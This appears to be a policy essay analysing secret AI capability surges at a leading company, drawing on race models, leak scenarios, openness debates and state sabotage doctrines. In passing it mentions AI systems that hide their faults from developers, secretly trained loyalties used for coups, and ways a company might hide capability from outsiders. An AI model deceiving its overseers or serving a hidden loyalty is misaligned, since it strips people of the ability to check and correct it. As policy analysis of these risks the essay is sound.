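The leader would have the best product on the market for the whole year, and that product would improve at the ordinary pace. In month 12, the leader would be selling a model no better than one it had built in the first two months. Outsiders who track released models would see nothing unusual, and a rival that distilled the product perfectly would still be 51 months of ordinary progress behind the leader's in-house model.

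A milder version has already happened, since outsiders could not tell from the models Anthropic sold that its pace had doubled. Anthropic did not need to choose its releases with secrecy in mind.

The company's accounts would offer a few hints that it was keeping a stronger model in-house. A model distilled from a much stronger one should be unusually cheap to run for its ability, so compute costs would fall relative to revenue. But Anthropic's compute costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, mostly because revenue grew. Outsiders could easily attribute a further fall to revenue growth too. The value of the company's internal use of its models would be a better clue, if the company continued to publish it.

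Some interviewees thought companies would want to sell more than this. One researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives for them to trade with the rest of the world", because AI companies know little about other industries. A drug company might pay far more for the strongest model than for one slightly better than its rivals', and might find uses for it that its developer would never think of. Anthropic plans to sell what Franzen describes as millions of autonomous collaborators working on weeks-long assignments. Each large sale would bring in money that a cautious company would forgo, and would also show outsiders a stronger model.

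The greater threat to the middle course is a rival that speeds up too. If the rivals in the example reach the leader's starting level in month 4 and then also move at five times the ordinary pace, they will be at 40 in month 12. If they sell their best models, the leader has to sell one at 41 to stay ahead, while the one it keeps is at 60. Released models would improve five times as fast from month 4, and anyone who follows the benchmarks would notice within weeks. If the rivals also held back their best models, the public trend would look normal while several companies surged. But each company could take customers from the others at any time by releasing a slightly better model, because it would already have stronger ones in-house.

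## Formal models and arguments on whether a leak makes things safer

A company might hide a surge for months behind ordinary-looking products. People who worry about AI disagree on whether a leak would make the world safer, partly because they have different kinds of leaks in mind. News of a surge gives governments and the public a chance to respond, while leaked methods or weights help rivals develop their own systems. Researchers have worked out some of the likely effects with race models, in which competitors can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

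### A race that the highest score wins

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

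A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose. For two teams, this gives the following safety levels, capped at 1.

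| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ / 2e for both teams |
| Only their own capability | x / (1 + e) for each team |
| Both capabilities | Δ / e for the leader, where Δ is the gap between the teams |

In one example, two companies, A and B, have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could range from 0 to 2. A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. Each company's score is its capability minus its safety level, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's capability, A must allow for B taking no precautions and scoring 1.2. A can keep its lead only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

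The same knowledge would make things safer if B were far behind. If B's capability were 0.4, for example, A could take every precaution, score 0.5 and still win.

| A's capability | B's capability | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs | | 33% | 42% |

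The difference between the averages comes entirely from strong leaders. When the leader's capability is 1 or less, the added danger from close rivals exactly offsets the reduced danger from distant ones. Above 1, a close rival still makes the leader cut precautions, but the benefit of a very distant rival is limited because the leader can't go beyond full precautions.

The result also depends on enmity and on µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

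| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level when both companies know the gap, but raises it by only a third when they don't. This makes shared knowledge the safer option in the last row of the table. When the maximum capability, µ, is 2, many leaders are already taking every precaution, so lower enmity helps them less. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and µ are both low, and to keep it private when either is high.

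Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether taking more risk would help it. A surging company can't return to that state, since it sees its own progress every day. The formal model also leaves out an asymmetry in what the companies would know, since the surging company could test its rivals' released AI models, while they could not test the ones it kept in-house.

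The model also doesn't show how people react when they learn they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an attempt to observe this, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe behaviour, as did participants' taste for risk. If news of a surge got out, every rival would learn that it was falling behind. The experiment may exaggerate or understate the effect on companies, because each participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk, while an AI disaster could harm everyone.

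### What changes when luck helps decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and give the state that is behind some chance of getting there first. With k for a state's score, x − s, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

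exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit this model approaches the earlier one. Two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), capped at 1. The table assumes an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness m | Chance that a state 0.1 ahead wins | Safety level of two equal rivals | Disaster risk |
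|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |

In the earlier model, the danger is greatest when two rivals are equally capable and know it. Luck makes such a pair much safer because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly as the role of luck grows, since the danger in that case comes mostly from weak states that gamble. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and less dangerous when it is below.

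Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a technology is the next version of an existing one. They also think states probably believe m is high when they expect fast progress. By that reasoning, news of a surge would be unusually dangerous, because it would show rivals where the leader stands and that m is high, meaning effort now turns reliably into progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between states in which doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can hold back a front-runner who would otherwise race. A surge that visibly worked would remove some of that doubt, which could also make a race more likely.

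In some of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples, secrecy made a race worse. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Public knowledge had a bad effect in the space race, where the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made President Eisenhower speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model's four combinations of large or small gaps and public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

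### Leaks that let a rival catch up

News changes only what a rival believes, but stolen methods or weights also change what it can do. Suppose again that A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 0.4, with an enmity of 1 and both capabilities known. A takes every precaution. If A's methods leak and raise B's capability to 1.0, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 50%. If B steals the weights and draws level, A takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, which would make level rivals more careful, but a narrower gap would still be more dangerous in a decisive race.

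Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion without equations. He considers what happens when companies publish their code and methods, which would narrow the gaps between them much as a leak would. He thinks a leader in a close race couldn't pause for, say, six months to finish safety work that might be possible only once the rest of the system exists. It also couldn't use a safe version of its AI that ran, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front would also make it more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

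Conclusions about openness differ largely because each author makes different assumptions about what people share. In *Racing to the precipice*, sharing information reveals how capable each team is without changing its capabilities. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects because it allows better oversight but may speed up the race. Openness about code and scientific methods worries him most when advanced AI is close. He notes that companies could publish now and stop later, but a policy they can reverse wouldn't assure anyone that they would share the benefits of advanced AI.

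A stolen copy also adds to the number of people who could cause a disaster. In the simplest race models, only the winner can cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, overall risk rises, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. If the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own capability, both choose half the safety level they would otherwise choose, unless they were already at the maximum. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival isn't very capable, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leak of methods or weights is one way for it to catch up.

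A leader could also share some technical knowledge in return for a laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models this exchange, and in the model each side keeps to the deal because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The idea is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. A company or government whose methods have already leaked has less to offer in such a deal, so a leak could make an agreement less likely as well as narrowing the gap between leader and laggard.

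### The argument for letting the world know

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would leave too few people to judge whether the AI was safe. He expects that only a few dozen people inside the company would be responsible for checking whether its newest systems could be trusted. Company leaders and a few officials, who would be tired, rushed and inclined to believe that their own project was going well, would decide which warnings to take seriously. AI that hides its faults from its developers would be especially dangerous in these conditions, because one such failure in a system with wide access to the company's machines would be enough to cause serious harm.

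Opening up would bring in people with less to lose from bad news. Kokotajlo thinks outside experts could multiply the brainpower spent on checking safety by 10 to 1,000. Bostrom suggests outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because a company soon finds out if its model performs badly but can fool itself for much longer about whether the model is safe. Outside researchers may also care more about public benefit than the company's own staff.

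Secrecy could also concentrate power, which would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how someone might use advanced AI to seize a country. A coup today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. AI systems could do much of that work without refusing, especially if somebody had secretly trained them to be loyal to one person. A company that surged alone might also have hacking or military planning abilities that nobody else could match.

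Stix and colleagues similarly warn that an intelligence explosion inside a company could let it accumulate power without outsiders noticing and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They propose "targeted transparency", in which a company tells cleared staff and government agencies, rather than the public, about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards before using the model internally. In return, the government might give the company energy and better security.

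Kokotajlo thinks telling only the government may not be enough, because even a company leader who meant to grab power would want to tell the president. An uninformed president might shut the project down after hearing from a whistleblower, but a president who had already agreed to protect it from foreign spies would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The leader would then gain a powerful ally while the public remained uninformed.

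Openness could also help companies that want to slow down but don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor one another properly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm continues, hoping the others will give up first. Secret internal models make monitoring much harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers publicly.

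Kokotajlo proposes several ways of making a secret surge difficult without publishing the weights:

- chief executives promise publicly not to train such systems in secret
- companies publish the scores of their best internal models once those scores pass a set level
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally
- companies publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and let staff criticise them without asking permission.

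Giving that many researchers access would create a risk of distillation. If 10,000 researchers each asked about as many questions as the average fraudulent account that Anthropic linked to distillation, they would collect almost 7 million answers. A few researchers could do real harm by passing their answers to a competitor, though monitoring would catch some of them. Publishing internal test scores would carry much less risk of distillation and would still reveal a surge.

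### The argument for keeping it inside

People who favour secrecy mostly want to preserve time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. He expects that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it might skip the precautions a responsible project would take, and the Americans would have to hurry in response. Terrorists or hostile governments could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it to look for new weapons. He also regards security as a first defence against the AI itself, since measures that prevent theft can help contain a badly behaved model.

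How much caution a lead could allow depends on what rivals have. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead, moves at five times the ordinary pace for three months, and then stops to work on safety. In those three months it has made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress. A rival moving at the ordinary pace is still one month short of where the leader's surge started.

| What the rival does next | How long the leader can stop before the rival draws level |
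|---|---|
| Continues at the ordinary pace | 16 months |
| Reaches the leader's starting point a month later and begins its own fivefold surge | 4 months |
| Gets the methods at once and begins a fivefold surge | 3.2 months |
| Gets the weights at once | No time |

Leaked methods help a rival a great deal if it couldn't have started a surge by itself. In that case, the leak cuts the leader's available pause from 16 months to just over three. If the rival was a month from surging anyway, the leak shortens the pause by less than a month. So people who think rivals are close behind have less reason to worry about a leak of methods than people who expect one company to pull away. Either group could still worry about a leak of the weights.

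A thief that caught up with the leader by stealing its model weights would still need chips to pull ahead. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it would progress at half the ordinary pace. If the leader stopped for four months, the thief would get ahead by two months of ordinary progress, which the leader could make up in about two weeks once it resumed. A state or criminal group in this position would not have won the race, so the main danger would be what it did with the stolen model.

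*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several actors can do something irreversible, so the least cautious may decide for all of them. A leak of weights to many people would make this worse. If each holder had a 5% chance of using a model recklessly, the chance that at least one of ten holders did so would be about 40%. This assumes the holders are independent and equally careful, but thieves are probably less careful than the company they stole from.

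### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

A protected lead gives a company time for safety, but the company may not use it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A company far ahead might likewise find new reasons to keep hurrying, such as customers, military uses or a rival it imagined to be closer than it was.

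Anthropic's handling of Mythos gives some evidence on each side. The company probably gave up much of its lead by delaying the release, but its staff kept using the model for their own work. The delay held back sales but not research, which a cautious leader would have to slow in a confined surge.

Kokotajlo doesn't want people to rely on the leading company's caution. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading developers pause at the last minute and solve the problem of controlling their AI. He told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. It requires a handful of people to recognise the danger in time, stop, and then give up the power they have gained.

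He once thought that openness would start a race that a careless company would win, but he now thinks rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a surge even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If this comparison is right, secrecy would mainly hide a surge from the people who might impose limits, while the foreign rival it is meant to stop would know anyway.

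That reply is stronger for news of a surge than for methods or weights, because a spy who reports the surge has not necessarily taken the company's code. The reply also depends on how hard rivals are already trying, which is difficult to measure. A rival that heard about a surge could still move chips from customers to research. American companies may be worse at spying on each other than the Chinese government is at spying on them, so publicity might tell them things they would not otherwise learn.

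In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a leader has to hurry. They argue that when a country decides to race, its opponents become more likely to race, so it can't treat their choice as fixed. Supporters of racing instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, it could be useful for a company that slows down to let its rivals know. A secret pause would make the company safer for a while, but it couldn't persuade anyone else to pause.

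The two positions overlap. Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to have the weights, and Aschenbrenner's main concern is theft. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to share information about what their models can do and to give several independent groups access to them. They also want strong security, partly because an intruder could plant a secret loyalty in a model. A company could publish its test scores and safety reasoning while keeping its weights and best training methods in a guarded facility. It is less clear whether outsiders could check its claims without learning how it made such fast progress. The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic illustrate this difficulty.

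### Spies who notice a surge and sabotage it

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, rival states would discover it through espionage and then sabotage it. If the project kept control of its AI, its government could dominate the rivals, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

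Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state might begin by bribing or blackmailing an insider to spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb the data centres. They believe the threat of such attacks can deter a state from trying to build superintelligence alone. They want governments to make clear what would trigger an attack, and companies to build data centres far from cities. If they are right, a surge could stay hidden from the public but not from a hostile intelligence service, and the leak would end the surge.

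In a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to comparing the sabotage of AI projects with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would mean striking first to prevent something that might happen, which is closer to bombing another country's nuclear reactor. States would also have to judge when a project had gone too far, although AI progress has no obvious line comparable to a nuclear launch. An attacker might fail to destroy work that a company had spread over many sites, and a strike on another power's territory could start a war.

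Surges are hard to detect, which strengthens these objections. A state would probably need a source inside the company to recognise a surge in software. Suppose that one in ten of the large projects a state watches is a surge, and that its spies flag 80% of surges and 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag eight surges and nine ordinary projects. If the state attacked every flagged project, more than half of its attacks would hit a company that was not surging.

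Sabotage has worked before, but only temporarily. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the isolated network of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued. A similar delay would matter more during a surge, because a three-month setback would erase most of a company's four-month lead over its closest competitor, which might be in the same country. The attacker could therefore change which company won without stopping the race.

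The threat of sabotage could also make surges harder to see, because it would give a company a stronger reason to hide its progress, spread its work over more sites and put its data centres under military protection. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that a powerful state would consider attacking if it believed a rival was about to gain lasting dominance. It is much less certain that the state would know in time, or that an attack would leave the world safer than negotiation would. A company or government that told its rivals how far it had got might reduce false alarms, but it would also reveal when an attack would do the most damage.

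### Effects by what leaks and who receives it

These are judgements about the most likely direction, and most would change if rivals were much closer or much less hostile than the models assume. They cover leaks to foreign governments separately from leaks to companies, because a government can respond in ways a company can't.

| What leaks | Who receives it | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
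| News of the surge | The company's own government | Probably better, since it can demand tests or impose limits, though a few officials might misuse what they learn |
| News of the surge | The public and outside researchers | Probably better if the news comes with evidence that others can check |
| News of the surge | A company far behind | Little change, unless it persuades the company to stop trying or to steal |
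| News of the surge | A close competitor | Probably worse if small leads decide the race, better if luck matters more or enmity is low |
| News of the surge | A hostile state | Unclear, because it could lead to talks, theft or sabotage |
| Safety techniques | Anyone | Better, unless they also reveal how to make models more capable |
| Monitored use of the model | Vetted outside researchers | Probably better, with some risk of distillation |
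| Training methods | A rival with many chips | Worse, especially if it could not have started its own surge soon |
| Training methods | A group with few chips | Little change at first |
| Weights | A state with many chips | Much worse, because the leader loses the time it could have spent on caution |
| Weights | Criminals or a state with few chips | Little change to the race, but a serious risk of misuse |
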